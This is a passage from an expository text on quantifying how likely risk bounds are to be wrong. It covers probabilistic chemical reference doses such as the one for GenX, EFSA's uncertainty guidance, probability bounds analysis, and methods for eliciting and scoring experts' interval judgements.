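B adjusts for body size, because small animals usually need a larger dose per kilogram to show the same effect. S covers any other difference between the species for this chemical. V is the ratio between a typical person and the most sensitive 1%, if 1% is the chosen share. Another factor can allow for defects in the study, such as too short a duration.

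The distributions come from comparisons across many chemicals. After adjusting for body size, people and test animals are equally sensitive on average, so S has a median of 1. For a single chemical, people may be about three times more or less sensitive than test animals, and Chiu and Slob use that range as a 90% interval. They base V on 37 datasets on how people's bodies absorb and break down chemicals, and 26 on how strongly people react to the same internal dose.

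A computer combines the distributions by the Monte Carlo method, as in the *Reactor Safety Study*. An assessor who wants 95% confidence sets the limit at the value that only 5% of the results fall below. This limit, called a *probabilistic reference dose*, is a bound with a stated probability of being wrong.

### A limit for GenX

*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026) applies the method to HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical better known as GenX. The effect is cell loss in the testes of test animals, and the benchmark is an extra risk of 10%. The table gives the middle of each distribution and the ends of its 90% interval.

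| Input | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal benchmark dose (mg per kg per day) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Body size (B) | 8.0 | 11 | 15 |
| Other species differences (S) | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Most sensitive 1% of people (V) | 2.2 | 9.7 | 42 |

The middle estimate of the target human dose is 0.33 / (11 × 1 × 9.7), or about 0.003. To find the 95% limit, the assessor has to combine the spreads. The high ends are 1.6, 1.4, 3 and 4.3 times the middle values. If the distributions are lognormal and the errors independent, the combined factor k follows from

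(log k)² = (log 1.6)² + (log 1.4)² + (log 3)² + (log 4.3)²

which gives about 6.8. Dividing 0.003 by 6.8 gives roughly 0.00045, which the paper reports as 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram per day. Multiplying the four ratios together would have given 29 instead of 6.8, because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Chiu calls this "compounding conservatism".

The paper's ordinary reference dose for GenX is 0.001, twice the probabilistic one. About 17% of the distribution for the target human dose lies below 0.001, so there is about a 17% chance that more than 1% of people would reach the benchmark at the ordinary limit. The spreadsheet behind these inputs replaces the original distribution of V with a simpler curve, which raises its middle value from 5.7 to 9.7. With the original distribution, the chance of exceeding 1% is about 11%.

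The original distribution also gives the expected risk. At 0.001, the middle estimate of the share of people who would reach the benchmark is about 3 in a million, but the mean is about 5 in 1,000. Nearly all of the mean comes from the small chance that people differ far more in their sensitivity to GenX than in their sensitivity to most chemicals. An official weighing costs against benefits needs the mean, as the reactor regulators did. Using the middle estimate instead would understate the expected risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

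None of this covers the choice of effect. The EPA's 2021 reference dose for GenX is 0.000003, more than 300 times lower than the paper's. The agency started from a dose based on liver damage in mice and divided it by 3,000. If that damage matters for people, 0.001 could be a poor limit even if it protects the testes as well as the calculation suggests. Chiu and Slob concede that nobody yet knows how to quantify the uncertainty in choosing the study and the effect. Assessors usually pick the most sensitive result they can find. This makes the limit more cautious than its stated confidence suggests, especially for a chemical with many studies, but a more sensitive effect may not have been tested for.

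### Checking more than a thousand limits

Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the RfD*, automated the calculation for 1,464 reference doses covering 608 chemicals. The traditional limits were generally within a factor of ten of the probabilistic ones, which are set so that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of people are affected.

At the traditional limit, though, the upper 95% bound on the share of people affected was often several percent. If that bound is above 1%, the confidence that fewer than 1% are affected must be below 95%. Chiu and colleagues' chart of this confidence for each limit extends from about 30% to 100%. Their middle estimates of the share affected were mostly below 1 in 10,000, so the typical limit is probably very safe but has a small chance of being much less safe. How much this matters also depends on the effect, which ranged from a slight change in blood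 chemistry to death.

The uncertainty was largest where the data were worst. For a long study with a fitted benchmark dose, the 90% interval for the target human dose spanned a factor of about 50. For a short study in which even the lowest dose did harm, it spanned a factor of about 400. The old rule would have used extra factors in the second case, but their size was a convention that nobody had chosen to keep the confidence the same.

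Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks*, examined perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent that can damage the nervous system. At the EPA's limit for air, 0.0059 parts per million, they put the upper 95% bound on that risk at 0.3 to 1.5 per 1,000. This is much lower than several percent, but still 30 to 150 times the agency's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the cancer risk from the same air. An official who looked only at the cancer figure would think the solvent far safer than the analysis supports.

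The bound is a range because assessors can read the underlying study of exposed workers in two ways. If they treat 3.6 parts per million as a benchmark dose, the air concentration that keeps the risk below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence is 0.02 parts per million. If they start from 4.3 parts per million as the lowest level that did harm, they have to allow for the gap between that level and a benchmark dose, and the concentration is 0.004 parts per million. The two results differ by a factor of five, though they have the same stated confidence.

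Chiu and Slob also used the mouse tumour data to check the straight-line method for cancer. The result depends on how tumours arise, which nobody can settle from a single experiment. Either each animal gets a tumour once the dose passes that animal's threshold, or every dose gives every animal some chance of a tumour. The table shows the daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram, that each method would allow.

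| Cancer risk | Straight line | 95% limit, if thresholds | 95% limit, if a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.0062 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0034 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00022 | 0.0013 | 0.00018 |

For a risk of 1 in 100, the straight line allows a higher dose than either 95% limit, so the plausible upper bound is less cautious than its name suggests. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the line is about six times stricter than necessary if tumours have thresholds and slightly too lax if they don't. This is only one chemical, but it shows that an upper bound from this method does not always reach 95% confidence.

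### How far to trust an inferred miss probability

All these miss probabilities come from a model. They are not observed rates, like those from a quiz with known answers, because nobody has counted the people who fall ill at each chemical's reference dose. The model uses measured differences between species and between people for the chemicals that researchers have studied. Chiu and Slob acknowledge that researchers did not collect those data for this purpose, and that the chemicals may not be representative. The data are most limited on how much people differ in their reaction to the same internal dose.

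The figures are also averages over a class of chemicals. If a rule fails for 30% of chemicals, an assessor who knows nothing else about a new chemical should assume a 30% chance that the rule fails for it. A toxicologist who knows that some people lack the enzyme that breaks the chemical down should assume a higher chance. The method lets her replace the standard distribution with one specific to that chemical.

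Even so, this evidence is much better than any the physicists had about the chance of a flaw in a collider safety argument. Regulators apply one rule to many chemicals, and researchers have measured how much most of the rule's components vary. When an engineer sets a bound for a new program by judgement alone, there is no rule to test in this way.

### Asking assessors for a probability

Some food safety questions lack a standard rule or a stock of data. Under EFSA's 2018 guidance, assessors therefore judge how likely the possible answers are. The companion volume, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), favours probabilities over words because qualitative terms are ambiguous and often imply value judgements that are not the assessors' job. For example, "negligible" suggests that no action is needed.

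Experts don't have to give a full distribution. They may choose a single value and say how likely the true figure is to exceed it. They may also give that probability as a range. EFSA offers a standard scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
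| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |

If the experts can't narrow the probability at all, their range is 0 to 100% and they report that the assessment is inconclusive. An assessor who writes that exposure is "extremely unlikely" to exceed a certain level has given a bound on exposure and a range for its miss probability. (Whether experts judge such probabilities well is a question for experiment, and what a range of probabilities means is a question for theory.)

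### Combining bounds without knowing how they are linked

An assessment usually joins several such judgements. *Probability bounds analysis* combines them without requiring the experts to say how their errors are related.

Suppose one group of experts judges that there is at most a 5% chance that people's exposure to a contaminant exceeds some level L. Another group judges that there is at most a 10% chance that the harmful dose is below L. If exposure is no more than L and the harmful dose is no less than L, exposure can't exceed the harmful dose. So exposure can exceed the harmful dose only if at least one group's bound fails:

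P(exposure > harmful dose) ≤ P(exposure > L) + P(harmful dose < L) ≤ 5% + 10% = 15%

The chance that at least one bound fails is at most 15%, however the two errors are related. Both groups may have relied on the same faulty measurement, or one error may make the other less likely. If the errors were independent, the chance would be at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Assuming independence lowers the limit very little when both probabilities are small.

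The true probability may be far below 15%, since exposure could exceed L and still be below the harmful dose. The assessor can look for a tighter bound by replacing L with another value. If the experts also think there is at most a 1% chance that exposure exceeds 2L and at most an 11% chance that the harmful dose is below 2L, the bound falls to 12%.

The method gives weaker results with more inputs, as the GenX figures show. Taking the least favourable end of all four ranges gives a limit of 0.20 / (15 × 3 × 42), or about 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day. Each input has a 5% chance of being worse than the value used, so probability bounds analysis guarantees only that the limit's miss probability is at most 20%. If the errors are independent and lognormal, it is about 0.2%. The much smaller figure depends on independence, so the assessor ought to have a reason for assuming it. It seems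 reasonable to treat the difference between mice and people as independent of the difference among people, but it would be less reasonable to treat two judgements by the same expert that way.

EFSA wants evidence of how cautious its standard calculations are, and Benford and colleagues suggest using probability bounds analysis to provide it. If a standard calculation uses a cautious value for each of three inputs, and each value has at most a 2% chance of being too low, the result has at most a 6% chance of being too low. Each standard calculation needs this analysis only once, and assessors can then use it as before for cases without unusual features.

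### Objections from the trial year

Over a year, every EFSA panel and unit tried a draft of the guidance on at least one assessment. Benford and colleagues report that many of the concerns were about the role of expert judgement in putting numbers on uncertainty. EFSA's Scientific Committee answered that assessments depend on expert judgement anyway, so it should be rigorous and follow a formal procedure where appropriate. In the committee's view, uncertainty belongs to particular assessors at a particular time and a probability expresses what they know, so there is no correct figure for them to miss. Experts can therefore give a probability for any well-defined question, but that doesn't show the probability will be well calibrated.

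Some participants suggested that the guidance was irrelevant to certain kinds of work, where the law or the officials who use the advice require a plain yes or no. The committee replied that officials and assessors can agree beforehand how much certainty a plain answer needs. If they settle on 95%, for example, an assessor who is 97% sure that a product is safe can write "safe", and the reader knows roughly what the word means. This is a good answer as long as somebody publishes the criterion, because without it readers have a bound but can't tell how likely it is to be wrong.

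The committee required every assessment to address uncertainty in some way. It answered the complaint that uncertainty analysis takes too much time by saying that assessors can scale the analysis to fit a deadline of days or of years. A quick analysis may be a single judgement by the panel about the overall uncertainty.

### What the probability leaves out

Assessors can't always quantify every source of uncertainty. EFSA tells them to include as many as they can in one overall probability and to describe the rest in words. That probability is conditional on their assumptions about the rest, and they must say that they don't know how likely other conditions are. Benford and colleagues add that unknown unknowns cannot be included at all.

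Suppose a panel reports a 5% chance that exposure exceeds a safe level, assuming that a laboratory test detects every form of the contaminant. This conditional probability is easy to misread as the overall chance of exceeding the level. It is the same kind of figure as P(X | A) in Ord and colleagues' argument about colliders, the chance of a bad outcome if the reasoning is sound. The overall chance is at most 5% plus the chance that the assumption is false. If the panel is at least 90% sure of the assumption, the overall chance is at most 15%. If the panel doesn't say how likely the assumption is to be true, the 5% figure sets no upper limit on the overall chance.

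EFSA is right to want the unquantified part reported, since leaving it out would make the 5% look unconditional. But the official would often find a rough figure for the assumption more useful than a paragraph about it, because she has to decide how much weight to give the assumption either way, and she usually knows less about laboratory tests than the panel does.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

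In the United States, the National Academies recommended treating uncertainty numerically in 1994 and using probabilistic methods in 2009. The 2009 report also proposed estimating risks at low doses for effects other than cancer, which *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* called a significant departure from EPA practice. In 2023, *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* recommended replacing reference doses with doses tied to a stated risk. The 2026 paper on GenX reports that the EPA still had not codified a probabilistic approach, though some of its scientists had tried one on acrolein, an irritant found in smoke.

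Researchers have also used the method for chemicals that have no official limit. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* (2025) uses toxicity data for 10,145 substances to sort chemicals into broad hazard classes. Each probabilistic dose in its source data is the lower 95% limit on the dose that would affect 1% of people. A standard calculation that includes a stated confidence can therefore take almost as little work as the old rule, which removes one of the main arguments for leaving the confidence out.

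In Europe, some EFSA assessments now routinely include the probability that a stated bound is wrong. For imported plants, EFSA's plant health experts report the minimum number in every 10,000 that they are 95% certain will be free of a given pest. In other areas, EFSA's guidance allows several ways of expressing uncertainty. Hart and colleagues list eight kinds of statement that an EFSA assessment can produce, from a full probability distribution to a conclusion with no expression of uncertainty. They also found little evidence on how well the public understands any of them.

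Chiu mentions lack of training as one reason chemical regulation has been slow to change. Another is that a probabilistic limit requires the regulator to state its protection goal. In a country of 300 million, a limit that allows 1% of people to be affected would allow harm to three million if everyone were exposed at that level. The traditional reference dose may protect people no better, but regulators can set it without stating how much harm it allows.

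## Asking experts how sure they are of their own intervals

Unlike a chemical regulator, an engineer who judges a new program has no standard rule with a measurable failure rate, so somebody has to ask her how likely her bound is to be wrong. An interviewer can ask for an interval that she is 90% sure contains the true value, which fixes the confidence and lets her choose the width. Or he can let her give any interval and then ask how sure she is that it does.

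If she had a complete probability curve in her head, she could read both answers off it and they would agree. When psychologists have asked people both questions about quantities with known values, the answers usually haven't agreed.

### 90% intervals that miss most of the time

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 quantities. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group knew more about one half. The researchers told everyone to expect about four of the 40 intervals to miss the true value. The intervals contained the true value 41% of the time for percentages and 39% for other quantities, which is about 24 misses in 40. If people's errors follow a bell curve, the intervals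 should have been about three times as wide to reach 90%.

Knowing the subject helped surprisingly little. On the percentage questions, experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The experts' intervals were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the other questions, experts did somewhat better than novices, at 43% against 36%.

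People who consult experts don't seem to know this. When McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to 136 other students, the students guessed that the experts' intervals would contain the true value 75% of the time and the novices' 48%. Their guess was roughly right for the novices but badly wrong for the experts, who are the people a decision-maker would ask.

Expertise made more difference in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, where 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. A calibrated forecaster's intervals would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' intervals contained 1.82 on average and the laypeople's 0.49. But all four outcomes came from one pandemic, so anyone who misjudged its overall size could easily miss several.

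Asking people to think again doesn't help much either. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants gave 90% intervals twice, and some had to imagine before the second attempt that their first answer was wrong. Depending on the group, the intervals contained the true value an average of 30% to 34% of the time on the first attempt and 31% to 35% on the second.

The best result McKenzie and colleagues mention comes from a 1982 study of professional auditors, whose 98% intervals for account balances contained the true value 93% of the time. The task was close to the auditors' daily work, and the researchers had trained them in stating probabilities and let them revise their answers. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which of these helped.

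### Changing the question

Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for a single range that they were 80% sure contained the truth. They asked others for two values, one they were 90% sure the truth was above and one they were 90% sure it was below. In theory both methods give the same interval, with a 10% chance of the truth falling beyond each end. According to the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%. Soll and Klayman attribute the difference to people searching their memories twice when they consider each end separately, which brings up more varied evidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight, and the separate bounds still missed 43% of the time, about twice the intended 20%.

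Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, asked people how sure they were of intervals produced under instructions to be 90% confident. Their stated confidence could be 50% or less, but the intervals contained the true value even less often than that. People also gave intervals of similar width whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. They were less overprecise when they could choose their own interval and state how confident they were in it.

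This may explain a result from Budescu and Du's 2007 study of investors' judgements about stocks. The investors' 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. If people give roughly the same interval whatever confidence level they are asked for, its hit rate is bound to match the request at some level, so good calibration at 70% is partly luck. For the same reason, an interviewer who asks for a 90% interval shouldn't assume that the expert is 90% sure of the interval she gives.

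### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, built these findings into a standard format. For each quantity, the interviewer asks:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures?

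In the older three-step format, the expert answers the same first three questions but is told in advance how sure of her interval she should be, instead of choosing this herself in a fourth step.

Three small studies tested the format. Groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted the sizes of marine invertebrate populations. After the researchers adjusted every interval to 80% confidence, the pooled hit rate was 68.1%, so the experts were overconfident by 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). This error was much smaller than in most earlier experiments.

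It is less clear how much of this came from the fourth step. Only the second and third studies bear on the comparison with three steps. They gave a difference of 0.61 standard deviations in favour of four steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the gain could be anything from negligible to very large. Many of the earlier experiments used trivia questions and students, so comparing 68.1% with their hit rates doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

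The four-step format also asks for the bounds before the best estimate, to keep experts from fixing on one number and staying too close to it. Psychologists tested this in three online experiments with 550 usable participants. Everyone answered all four questions, but half gave their best estimate first and half gave it last. The order had no significant effect on the width of the intervals, on people's confidence in them or on how often they contained the true value. Giving the bounds first may have made the best estimates slightly more accurate.

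The intervals, adjusted to 80% confidence, contained the true value 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments. These rates are close to the experts' 68.1%, although the participants were members of the public answering questions such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head. The fourth question therefore gives a more realistic confidence level than a fixed 90% instruction, but an expert who says she is 80% sure may be right about two times in three, so a reader should still expect the real miss probability to be higher than the stated one.

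### Putting the answers on one scale

One expert may be 60% sure of her interval and another 90% sure of his. To compare them, analysts stretch or shrink each interval to a common confidence. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, use a simple proportion. If b is the best estimate, l and u are the lower and upper bounds, m is the expert's confidence and j is the common level, then

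new lower bound = b − (b − l) × j/m

new upper bound = b + (u − b) × j/m

Suppose an expert expects 40 turtles to be stranded on a coast and is 60% sure the number will be between 30 and 60. To convert this to an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from 40 to each bound by 80/60, or about 1.33, which gives a range of about 27 to 67.

The rule is only an approximation, even in easy cases. To go from 50% to 90% confidence, it multiplies the interval's width by 1.8, but a bell curve requires 2.4. To reach 100%, it doubles the 50% interval, though no finite interval covers all of a bell curve. Stretching intervals with this rule therefore leaves them too narrow, which adds to the overprecision the rule is supposed to help measure.

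For risks near zero it can fail completely. Take an expert whose best estimate of a failure probability is 2 in 10,000. She gives a range of 0.5 to 8, a factor of four in each direction, and is 50% sure of it. An analyst who wants 90% intervals could convert her answer in several ways:

| Failures per 10,000 demands | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Her 50% interval | 0.5 | 8 |
| 90%, by the simple proportion | −0.7 | 12.8 |
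| 90%, same proportion applied to the logarithms | 0.16 | 24 |
| 90%, if her belief is lognormal | 0.07 | 59 |

A failure probability can't be negative, so Hemming and colleagues cut off impossible values at zero. This corrects the lower bound, but a safety engineer cares about the upper one. If the lognormal curve describes the expert's belief, she thinks there is an 18% chance that the true figure is above 12.8, instead of the 5% that a 90% interval should leave above its upper bound. Her four answers don't show whether the curve fits. For a small risk, it is safer to ask her directly for a figure that she thinks has only a 5% chance of being too low.

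Hemming and colleagues partly guard against such errors by showing the experts the converted intervals and asking them to change any that don't match their beliefs. They also point out that the fourth question doesn't establish how the remaining doubt is divided between values above and below the interval. If an expert is 80% sure that a failure probability lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the chance that it is above 1 in 1,000 could be anything up to 20%. Most of her doubt may be about whether it is below 1 in 10,000, which wouldn't make the upper bound wrong. An interviewer who wants the miss probability of an upper bound has to ask about that bound separately.

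### Asking a group

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines the four-step question with discussion. Each expert first answers privately. A facilitator then shows the group everybody's answers without names, and the members compare evidence and clear up misunderstandings. They don't have to reach agreement. Each expert answers again in private, and the analyst averages the second answers.

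Hemming and colleagues tried it on quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure at the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and starfish numbers. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, and 58 of the participants stayed for the second round. Thirteen of the 14 questions could be checked. After conversion to 80% confidence, the groups' averaged intervals had a median hit rate of 69% before discussion and 77% afterwards, and their typical width did not change.

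With 13 questions, a rise from 69% to 77% means ten hits instead of nine. All eight groups faced the same 13 questions, so one unusual outcome could affect several of them. No control group answered twice without discussion. The result is encouraging, but too weak to show that discussion removed the overprecision.

The clearest benefit of discussion was that it caught mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish for each two-minute search of a reef, realised during the discussion that this was wrong, and changed it to 0.6, much closer to the actual density of 0.14.

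The study gives little support to the usual ways of choosing experts. Years of experience and self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy, and people whom colleagues had recommended as experts were not clearly more accurate than those recommended as novices. Women's 80% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, although the women's intervals were also somewhat wider. When recommending experts, participants had named more than twice as many men as women.

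Averaging has a weakness that did not show up in the reef study. Suppose one expert gives 0 to 10 and another gives 20 to 30. Averaging their lower and upper bounds gives 10 to 20, an interval that both experts thought unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging their full distributions, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 reactor study did, would keep the disagreement visible. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound would also do this, but the interval would be very wide.

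### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts with better records. Besides the questions under study, the analyst asks each expert *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert states three values that he or she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the truth should fall into a calibrated expert's bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

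If pᵢ is the share expected in each bin, sᵢ is the observed share and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

The *information score* is higher for experts who concentrate their belief in a small part of the plausible range. If rᵢ is the share of that range in bin i, the score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores. The analyst can set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight.

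In an example with ten calibration questions, experts A and B both put their middle value at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but B's intervals are a third as wide as A's.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 90% interval | 20 to 80 | 40 to 60 |
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Hits out of ten | 8 | 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
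| Product | 0.19 | 0.0021 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

B has five times A's information score but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores vary over several orders of magnitude and information scores don't. This is deliberate, and it means an expert can't make up for frequent misses by giving narrow intervals. But the calibration score depends heavily on a few questions. If A had missed two more questions, one on each side, A's calibration score would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.10.

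Analysts can rarely ask enough questions to measure one person's calibration well. *Expert Status and Performance*, which drew on both Cooke's method and the four-step question, used five to ten questions per group. On ten questions, an expert whose 80% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time will still get eight or more right about one time in six, and a perfectly calibrated expert will get six or fewer right about one time in eight.

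Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, designed a formal test that assumes experts are badly calibrated until the evidence shows otherwise. Simulations suggested that the test needs at least 80 questions to identify good experts better than comparing hit rates does, but the researchers think 10 to 30 questions is realistic. In a Japanese panel on nuclear waste, the best performer's 90% intervals contained 14 of 16 true values, and that expert still did not pass the test.

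Short tests can detect very poor calibration. One of the reef experts examined by Dharmarathne and colleagues gave 90% intervals that contained only five of 13 true values. A calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 attempts. A short test may also be enough for Cooke's method, which only has to tell better experts from worse ones, not certify anyone as calibrated.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

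Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, pooled 33 studies that had used the method since 2006. They compared weighted averages of the experts' distributions with equally weighted ones, scoring each by calibration multiplied by information. The weighted average scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison uses the same questions to set the weights and to score the result, which favours the weighted average.

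A fairer comparison uses some of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test the weighted average. The decision analyst Robert Clemen did this in 2008 for 14 earlier studies, leaving out one question at a time, and found that the weighted average did better in nine. If the two methods were equally good, weighting would do better in nine or more of the 14 studies about one time in five. Cooke objected that leaving out a single question is unfair to his method, because it raises the weight of the experts who did badly on that question.

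Colson and Cooke instead set the experts' weights using 80% of the questions and scored the weighted average on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. The weighted average scored higher than the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. It was less well calibrated on the new questions, but scored higher overall because it was about twice as informative.

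On this evidence, a regulator who wants the stated 5% to be as close as possible to the real chance of a miss should prefer equal weights, even though the resulting bound is looser. The weighted average may suit a planner who needs a range narrow enough to be useful.

### Scoring intervals one at a time

Hit rates are a poor way to reward experts. Anyone can hit 90% of the time by giving an absurdly wide interval for nine questions and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth. The *interval score*, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, removes this loophole. For an interval from l to u that has a stated miss probability α, and a true value x, the score is

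(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

and lower scores are better. The distance is zero if the interval contains the truth. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of miss costs as much as 20 units of width.

With this penalty, an expert gets her best expected score by reporting the interval she actually believes. If she raises her upper bound u by a small amount d, she adds d to the width, but she reduces the penalty for a miss by (2/α) × d if the true value x is above u. The added width equals the expected reduction when P(x > u) is α/2. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so she does best by setting the upper bound where she sees a 5% chance that the truth is above it. By the same reasoning, she should see a 5% chance that the truth is below the lower bound.

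McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of the price of a house, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, they expect many people to prefer the narrow estimate, though it missed. The narrow estimate also has the better interval score, where lower is better. Treated as a 90% interval, it scores 140,000 (its width of 40,000 plus 20 times the 5,000 it missed by), and the wide one scores 600,000. If the house sells for more than $548,000, the wide estimate has the better score.

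Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues used the same score on language models in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025). They asked several models for 99% intervals on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On average, the intervals contained the true value 65% of the time. The researchers then used other questions with known answers to work out how much to widen the intervals. The widened intervals contained the true value 99% of the time, and the average interval score fell by 54%. The models' overconfidence was regular enough to correct, provided that the new questions resembled the old ones. Models released since the test may do better or worse.

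### Narrow intervals as informative answers

Dorst and Mandelkern think a narrow interval may be a sensible answer to the question people think they are answering, whereas the work above treats it as an error. In conversation, someone who asks a guest when they will arrive would rather hear "between five and half past" than "between noon and midnight". Yaniv and Foster's finding supports this view, since people preferred a precise estimate that just missed the true value to a vague one that included it.

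Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for the expected value of a guess is

P(the guess is true) × J^(share of the possible answers that it rules out)

where J is at least 1 and is larger for a speaker who cares more about being informative. Apply this to an engineer who is judging a failure probability. Suppose she divides the possibilities into five ranges. She gives 2% to anything above 1 in 10, 8% to the range from there down to 1 in 100, 20% to the next tenfold range, 40% to the one after that and 30% to anything below 1 in 10,000.

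| What she says | Chance it is true | Ranges ruled out | Value if J = 2 | Value if J = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Below 1 in 10 | 98% | 1 of 5 | 1.13 | 1.55 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 90% | 2 of 5 | **1.19** | 2.26 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 3 of 5 | 1.06 | **2.79** |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 4 of 5 | 0.52 | 1.89 |

With J at 2 she reports a bound of 1 in 100 and is 90% sure of it. With J at 10 she reports 1 in 1,000 and is 70% sure. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and neither answer is a mistake. A manager who hears only the bound therefore shouldn't assume that she was 95% sure of it or had any other standard level in mind.

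The account explains why people who have given a "90%" interval will often admit, when asked, that they are about 50% sure of it. It explains less well why McKenzie's participants missed 24 times in 40 after the researchers had told them to expect four misses. McKenzie and colleagues also report that when people estimate how many of their own intervals hit, their answers consistently fall between the confidence they were asked for and the actual hit rate. So part of the gap seems to come from a wish to be informative, and an interviewer can deal with that part by asking the fourth question. The question won't remove the rest, which is real overconfidence.

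### From starfish to rare disasters

The tests described here all use quantities that somebody can look up or measure within a reasonable time. Nobody can do that for the true frequency of core melts at a particular reactor, or for the chance that a collider makes a strangelet. An expert who is well calibrated about the cost of pipes may be badly calibrated about how often they burst. Cooke's method assumes that performance carries over from the calibration questions to the questions of interest, and nobody can check this directly for a rare disaster.

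The confidence levels tested are also too low. To support a worst-case failure probability of 1 in 1,000, an expert on shutdown software had to be 99.91% sure of a stricter bound of 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that her bounds are wrong no more than 0.09% of the time, she would have to state about 3,300 bounds that can be checked and be right every time. Elicitation studies usually have between 10 and 30 questions, which is enough to show that people who say they are 80% sure tend to be right about 65% of the time, but not enough to distinguish 99.9% from 99%. A language model could answer 3,300 questions quickly, but its record would still cover only questions with known answers.

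When the true answer is unavailable, organisers sometimes use an agreed answer instead. In *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors for the management of natural resources*, the project team chose the most likely answer to each calibration question beforehand and later checked that the experts found these answers acceptable. To reduce the effects of overconfidence, the analysts then gave more weight to experts whose intervals overlapped more with the agreed answers. This measures agreement with the project team, so an expert who shares the team's mistakes will score well.

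## Giving a probability to an interval of probabilities

An interval for the number of starfish on a reef is wrong if divers count a number outside it. It is less clear what would make an interval of probabilities for a single event wrong. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an accident at one plant next year between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The accident will either happen or not, and neither outcome would show that her interval was wrong. Theorists disagree about whether such an interval can have a miss probability, depending on what they think the interval represents.

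### What an expert will buy and sell

Suppose a ticket pays £10,000 if a shutdown system fails the next time the plant needs it. An expert who puts the probability of failure at exactly 1 in 2,000 values the ticket at £5, so she will buy it for less and sell it for more. De Finetti thought every rational person must have a single price like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and the statistician Peter Walley later built a theory without it.

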